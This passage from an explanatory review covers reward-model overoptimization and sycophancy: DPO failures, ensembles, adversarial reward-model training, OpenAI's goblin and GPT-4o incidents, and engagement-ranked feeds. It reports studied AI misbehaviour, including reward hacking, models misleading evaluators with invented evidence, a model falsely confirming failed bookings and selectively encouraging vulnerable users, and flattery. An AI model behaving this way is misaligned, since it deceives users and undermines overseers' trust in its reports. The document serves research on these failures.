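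The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring, because one might expect a more capable policy to find a reward model's errors sooner. But the evidence is thin because, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, it comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

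The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty only stopped training early, which a developer can do without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

### Methods without a separate reward model

If the reward model is the weak point, leaving it out might seem to solve the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by training the language model on the comparisons themselves. It relies on a fact about the KL-penalized objective, which is that the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Turned around, this means that any policy implies a reward:

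r(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore substitute this expression into the formula for labelers' choices and train the language model to fit those choices without reinforcement learning.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality also rose with KL divergence and then dropped in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths, and asked GPT-4 whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset. Under the loosest penalties, the models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

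Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve but do not show which equation describes it.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or none under IPO. This need not conflict with the earlier finding on policy size, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model. A larger policy is therefore a larger reward model, and larger reward models were also more robust to optimization in the earlier experiments.

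Rafailov and colleagues attributed the failure to how little the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO fits these votes perfectly whenever the first two answers are equally likely, even if both are almost impossible and nearly all the probability goes to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so they allow a great many such solutions. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were missing from the data.

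### Revisions from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model. If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula adds βd log k to the gain. Under their assumptions, each round restarts the curve, so the highest achievable gain is k times as large. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds with small models and found a much smaller benefit. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most variants gained little after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives.

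Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the rule for data that the 2022 paper lacked. In their simplified model, a policy picks from many answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit and may do harm. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

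The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy.

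In newer reinforcement learning runs, gold reward has sometimes leveled off instead of declining. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 billion to 2 billion parameters with a standard KL penalty. Between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in proxy reward had no counterpart in gold reward, but gold reward fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. An exploratory run with a looser penalty lost more gold reward than runs with tighter ones. This fits the 2022 finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, because a policy that has stopped changing cannot get much worse.

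Policies can develop bad habits even when the average stays flat. One proxy in this experiment favored confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. The other proxy favored the appearance of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67 to 98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

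A better score on a fixed test also does not make a reward model safer to optimize, so developers who choose one by its test accuracy may pick the wrong one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason in writing before choosing between two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but story-writing policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different training methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

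### Whether the pattern depends on the gold model

The gold standard in most of these experiments was itself a learned model, with errors of its own. When the proxy could choose among 30,000 answers to the riddle, it picked one about a pothole, and the gold model mistakenly scored this at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the sponge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies relied on such synthetic set-ups, because human evaluation is costly and too slow to keep up with a training run. As a precaution, researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The next section covers that paper's remedy, which is to combine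 several reward models.

Human judges have nevertheless seen the same pattern. Two years before the gold-model experiments, Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the labelers' ratings, but further optimization lowered them, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

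*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared human and simulated feedback. When people supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts, quality rose and then fell as optimization increased. The same happened with 13 simulated annotators when the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of their training labels. Quality did not decline when a single GPT-4 prompt was the judge, even though this judge agreed with the human majority slightly more often than an individual person did. *AlpacaFarm* attributes the difference to the variability of human choices, which makes the reward model worse. The gold model of Gao and colleagues labeled its pairs with perfect consistency, so a reward model trained on real people's choices may fail sooner than their curves suggest.

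Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of a learned judge. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first raised the share of correct answers and then lowered it as n grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar bias in robot control, where larger values of n increasingly favor actions with overoptimistic scores.

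Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the turn as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, and correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers the wider spread. With few samples the average decides the race, and with many samples the spread does. Wrong answers catch up at roughly

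n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about 260 samples, or at about seven if the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5.

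## Attempts to make reward models withstand optimization

Optimization does harm when it finds answers that a reward model scores far too highly. Since 2023, researchers have tried combining several reward models, stopping optimization while the reward still tracks answer quality, and training reward models on answers they had overrated. These methods usually delayed the decline in true quality, and a few prevented it at the levels of optimization tested.

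### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. The team tried three ways of merging the five scores into one reward. They took the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

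reward = mean − λ × variance

Suppose four members score a bad answer at 0 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 5, while all five score a good answer at 0.8. The bad answer wins on the average, 1 to 0.8, but loses if only the lowest score counts. It also loses under the variance penalty, because its variance is 4, which lowers its reward to −1 when λ = 0.5.

The experiments copied the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and, in the main runs, reward models of only 44 million. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score did not fall with either the lowest-score or the penalty method, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. The plain average led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and penalty methods reduced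 the decline but did not remove it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

An ensemble can only cancel errors that its members do not share. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

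With a correlation of 0.5, five members cut the variance by 40 percent, and no number of members can cut it by more than half.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much reward models have in common. They pretrained T5, a small Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each set were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers.

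Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs therefore did better. On Reddit summarization, with the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's 90 percent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3 percent for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3 percent for single reward models. The gain is modest given that it requires pretraining a model five times.

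The policies also learned habits that no ensemble stopped. Lists made up about 8 percent of the chatbot answers in the human comparisons, but roughly half of the answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers, presumably because leaving numbers out avoids getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explained that ensemble members disagree about borderline answers but can all err in the same direction on answers far from their training data. When that happens, disagreement between the members does not reveal the error.

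The same objection applies to theoretical versions of the lowest-score method. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) looks for the best policy under an adversarially chosen reward model. As Eisenstein and colleagues noted of similar proposals, such methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws that every candidate reward model inherits from pretraining.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

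Running five reward models on every answer takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three scoring layers and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, the training settings and the exact starting checkpoint, and then averaged their weights into a single model. This model takes no more compute to run than a single ordinary reward model. Averaging works only because the shared pretraining keeps the weights compatible.

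The researchers used a simplified model to show why this might help with noisy labels. Suppose a fraction p of training runs learn to use a feature of the text. Averaging the scores makes that feature's influence proportional to p, while averaging the weights makes it proportional to p². With weight averaging, a feature that 90 percent of runs learn outweighs one that 10 percent learn by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. This nearly eliminates features that only a few runs learn, which are often accidents of mislabeled examples.

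The experiments used Reddit summaries labeled by a large language model. During training, a separate control reward rose and then collapsed, and averaging more models delayed the collapse. A policy trained with six averaged models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons, as judged by the labeling model. Averaging ten models delayed the control reward's collapse further but did not raise its peak. The comparison with ordinary ensembles is less informative because the ensembles had only two members.

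Weight averaging does not correct errors that every run learns, because the features behind them keep their full weight. Ramé and colleagues acknowledged that if each reward model relies on length, the average probably will too.

### Holding each reward at its useful limit

Constrained training leaves the reward model unchanged and limits how high the policy may push its score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the term "proxy point" for the score beyond which further gains lower true quality. They studied GPT-2, a small early language model, writing the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They estimated true quality by averaging other measures of text quality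 and variety.

The team first trained policies on each reward alone and recorded the reward value at which the quality measure peaked. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards. On this surface, quality peaked at different reward values than in the separate runs, because the rewards are correlated. A developer who finds a safe limit for each reward separately can therefore get both wrong.

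In one version of the method, training keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to hit its proxy point. Each reward has a weight that adjusts during training:

change in weight ∝ target − current reward

The weight grows while the reward is below its target and shrinks once the reward passes it. The weight can become negative, which penalizes the policy for pushing the reward further. Moskovitz and colleagues reported better evaluation scores than with fixed weights, and developed a version that finds the proxy points within a single run.

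Both versions need measurements of true quality to locate the limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted the method to a single learned reward model. Finding the proxy point still required training policies without a KL penalty and plotting them against a gold model. The method is a more refined form of early stopping, and it does not make the reward model harder to exploit beyond the limit.

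### Training on the answers that fool the reward model

Adversarial training comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues asked for in 2021. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy whose only purpose was to find answers that a target reward model overrates. The difficulty is recognizing such answers without a human judge, and they used a second reward model for this. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacking policy earns

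R₁ − λR₂ when R₁ is above the starting policy's average, and R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C ensures that an answer the target rates low always receives less reward than one it rates high. When λ is above 1, the policy gets the highest reward for answers that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low.

Disagreement between reward models had a strong negative correlation with gold scores among the attacker's answers (−0.70) but almost none among ordinary answers (−0.05). This suggests that a penalty for disagreement, like the one Coste and colleagues used, mostly adds noise until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

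The attack worked on three leading reward models of very different sizes. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 100 percent of sampled pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83 percent for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, and 79 percent for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. Policies that the team had simply trained far past their best point produced such failures in only 18 to 24 percent of pairs. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

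Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 of the attacker's answers with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary answers as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the gold-model version of the experiment, the peak score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline.

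The procedure uses about three times as much computing power as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too alike. The procedure also misses any answer that both reward models overrate, a weakness it shares with ensembles. A reward model that resists one attacker after two rounds may still fail against another that searches differently.

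Later work supports this general approach. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) used the reward model to guide the search for its own failures. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. It found that the resulting policies drifted less from the starting model and that a judging model preferred their answers. The reward model given the most adversarial training did worse on ordinary validation data than the one given none, yet it produced better policies. As in the story-writing experiment in the previous section, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to robustness.

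### Benchmarks, repairs and rubrics

By 2026 researchers had built tests specifically for these failures. *HARVE* (2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each match a good answer with one that games the reward. The pairs cover 13 kinds of gaming, and all eight reward models tested failed severely on some kinds. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) attacked reward models with meaningless text and concluded that good performance on familiar inputs guarantees little about performance on unfamiliar ones.

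*HARVE* also repairs reward models without retraining. A typical reward model ends by multiplying its internal features by a list of weights and adding up the results. From a few example pairs, the method estimates which directions in the feature space are associated with gaming, and removes the part of the weights that points along them. The edited models resisted gaming better and kept their general ability. But they were tested on choosing between two prepared answers, which is much milder than training a policy against them, since training can exploit directions that the edit didn't remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that repairs aimed at a single bias redirect optimization pressure elsewhere.

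*InfoRM* (2024) tried to avoid listing the biases. It compresses the reward model's internal representation during training to keep only information relevant to preferences, and uses the same representation to flag overoptimization. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), shows that many gamed answers are overlong advice, for example about growing cacti, or needlessly cautious refusals.

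Another option is to replace the single preference score with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judging model checks one by one. A rubric is easier to inspect than a single score, but it is still a proxy. If a medical rubric gives points for mentioning side effects and recommending a doctor, an answer can earn those points while misidentifying the illness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that heavy optimization will worsen whatever the rubric omits. The judge can also make mistakes. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* cites earlier research in which empty characters and malformed tokens exposed weaknesses in models that check answers.

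### The goblins

A small case at OpenAI shows how an error in a reward spreads through a product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company did not consider this alarming. After GPT-5.4, mentions of these creatures became more common still, and staff traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest.

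OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets investigators audited, that reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Some of the model's outputs also went into the data for later supervised training, where the model learned to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

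OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in its coding app to avoid mentioning them unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*).

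The methods in this section might not have caught this. One goblin in one answer is harmless and arguably charming, so an attacker looking for bad answers would have passed over it. The problem is how often the creatures appear across thousands of conversations, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect. Users and employees noticed the pattern instead.

### Whether any reward model resists unlimited optimization

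No experiment has shown that any reward model withstands optimization. In the nearest result, answer quality did not decline when ensembles of reward models were used to select the best of 12,500 answers per prompt. But that is a KL divergence of only about 8.4, and the same ensembles did overoptimize in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) found no remedy for reward hacking that holds up as capabilities grow rapidly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still tells developers not to trust a high reward-model score without fresh human judgments and adversarial tests.

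## Human approval as a proxy: flattery and persuasive errors

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a reward model's scores match the judgments of the people it learned from. Even a perfect match would leave the weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about, because people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Researchers have since measured how training exploits this weakness, and in April 2025 it affected ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users.

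### Why training can reward seeming right

The share of answers that raters approve depends on three numbers:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the chance that raters approve a correct answer, and b is the chance that they approve a wrong one. If c is 50 percent, a is 80 percent and b is 40 percent, raters approve 60 percent of answers. A model could raise approval to 75 percent by getting 87.5 percent of its answers right. It could also reach 75 percent without becoming more accurate, by arguing well enough that raters approve 70 percent of its wrong answers. On hard tasks, a model may learn to argue more persuasively more easily than it learns to give better answers.

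*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A reward model trained on such judgments picks up the same weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the reward model may mislead people too.

Sycophancy is the form of this problem in which a model flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. Agreeing with a user who is right is accurate, so rewarding agreement does harm when the user is wrong.

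### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested the effect on people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for hard coding problems with an average of 34 tests each.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators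 matched each other.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

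| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first of these rewards, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, above the 50 percent expected from guessing at random between the reading task's two options.

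The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and avoided the contradictions in the original model's arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain their errors.

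As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small, however, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

The study also bears on the 2021 hope that monitors would spot deception. In earlier work, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. A similar probe did little better than chance on the models in this study, which had picked up misleading habits during ordinary training.

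### Training on feedback from users

Users reveal more about themselves in conversation than paid raters usually do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model can use that information. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

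Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or violence when those users rewarded encouragement.

Not every real user would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when that share was 2 percent, the model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. To see why, suppose most users give sound advice an average rating of 0.8, while the vulnerable 2 percent rate it 0.2 and rate encouragement 0.8. Giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 0.788, and tailoring the advice gets 0.8. The gain is enough to reward targeting but would be hard to notice in an overall average.

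Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, even when it made up three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after training on user feedback, including when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

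The main weakness of this evidence is that another language model played the users. The descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, although Williams and colleagues found the same targeting without that hint. The experiments therefore show that such feedback can teach a model to target particular users, but not how many real users would give that feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

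OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

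OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. The company published no experiment that separated the effects.

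OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The measures in such tests included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had used as a reward, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery would naturally do well on them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

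Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B test results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. These changes address the failure directly by letting human judgment overrule the proxy.

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy, but users can also stay satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them. OpenAI also promised a choice of default personalities in the post. One later option, "Nerdy", was the source of the goblins described in the previous section.

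### How much comes from human preferences

A general preference for flattery among raters would be an obvious source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this preference in three public datasets and found only a weak one. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered ratings in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

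Raters' preference for agreeable answers depended on who was rating and how. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure toward flattery by choosing their raters and instructions carefully.

Sycophancy can return when a judging model replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on criteria that emphasized the value and another on criteria that favored its opposite. The rate of inappropriate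 agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the emphasized values and 36.9 percent with their opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Sycophancy also appears before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. After learning only to imitate example answers, the models had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

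This suggests that much of the flattery in these models began as imitation, and that proxy gaming added to it in some cases. But the example answers came partly from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the smaller models may have copied habits that the larger ones developed through gaming. The evidence is also mixed, since *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy.

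### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Recent tests do not show a general decline in sycophancy, though one study found evidence against a rise. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments in the replies for and against what the user was inclined to do. They found no clear trend toward greater sycophancy in newer models.

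*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini on the same 350 prompts, scoring responses from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). The Flash models averaged 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.71 in 2.5 and 1.53 in 3.0. The judge was also a Gemini model, so small differences should be treated with caution.

Differences between models are much larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on messages that invited undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A test without such a profile may therefore understate sycophancy in assistants that remember their users.

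Results also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy, so a company could improve its model's score on one test while worsening it on another. SycEval checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, while ELEPHANT checks whether it protects the user's self-image, for example by taking their side in a quarrel. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), the two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

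A model can also get a lower score by resisting correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when a user endorsed it and when a reliable outside source did. Models that deferred less to users also tended to learn less from the reliable source. A simple remedy that Keough tested, an instruction to put truth before agreement, could have the same drawback. It cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, but the prompts were designed to invite undue agreement, so the result doesn't show whether the models would still accept a valid correction.

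### Whether flattery is simply what people want

One could argue that a model that flatters people is serving their preferences instead of gaming a proxy, because people enjoy flattery. Some evidence supports this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

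Whether flattery counts as gaming depends on the true objective. If a developer wants only to please users in the moment, flattery achieves the goal. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so the April update failed by the company's own standard. Users also have interests that a rating does not capture. In the 2025 experiments, some participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to one instructed to resist flattery.

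People's liking for flattery also has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to choose what to do in tasks such as investing and sharing money, and randomly assigned some to discuss the choice with a chatbot. Participants found a deliberately more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Weaker evidence suggested that they were also less willing to use it again.

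In the same experiment, the ordinary chatbot favored arguments for what people already leaned toward, yet talking to it moved them away from their initial leanings on average and made their answers to factual tasks more accurate. The useful information in its advice apparently outweighed the flattery. With the more sycophantic version, the shift away from initial leanings almost disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

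Persuasive errors cannot be defended as what people prefer. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts, so their evaluators had a reason to judge accurately, but the evaluators still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The simulated travelers who gave a thumbs-up to a false confirmation did not get the ticket they had asked for.

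## Engagement as a proxy in recommender systems

Users who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up mean to judge it. Most social media feeds instead learn mainly from what people do while scrolling, such as clicking, replying and watching. Since the 2021 paper warned about these signals, field experiments have measured part of the gap between what users engage with and what they say they want. On Twitter, ranking by engagement promoted political posts that users said they would rather not see. Researchers have had more difficulty finding effects of feeds on attitudes, and the effects they found were small.

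### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app, the recommender system gathers candidate posts, predicts how this user would react to each one, and sorts the posts by a score such as

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × expected minutes watched

The company chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that the platform's amplification of a tweet was especially sensitive to its like and reply rates.

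Suppose a company weights a click at 1, a reply at 20 and a minute of watching at 1. These weights and the predictions below are invented.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Minutes watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's guide to fixing a bicycle | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

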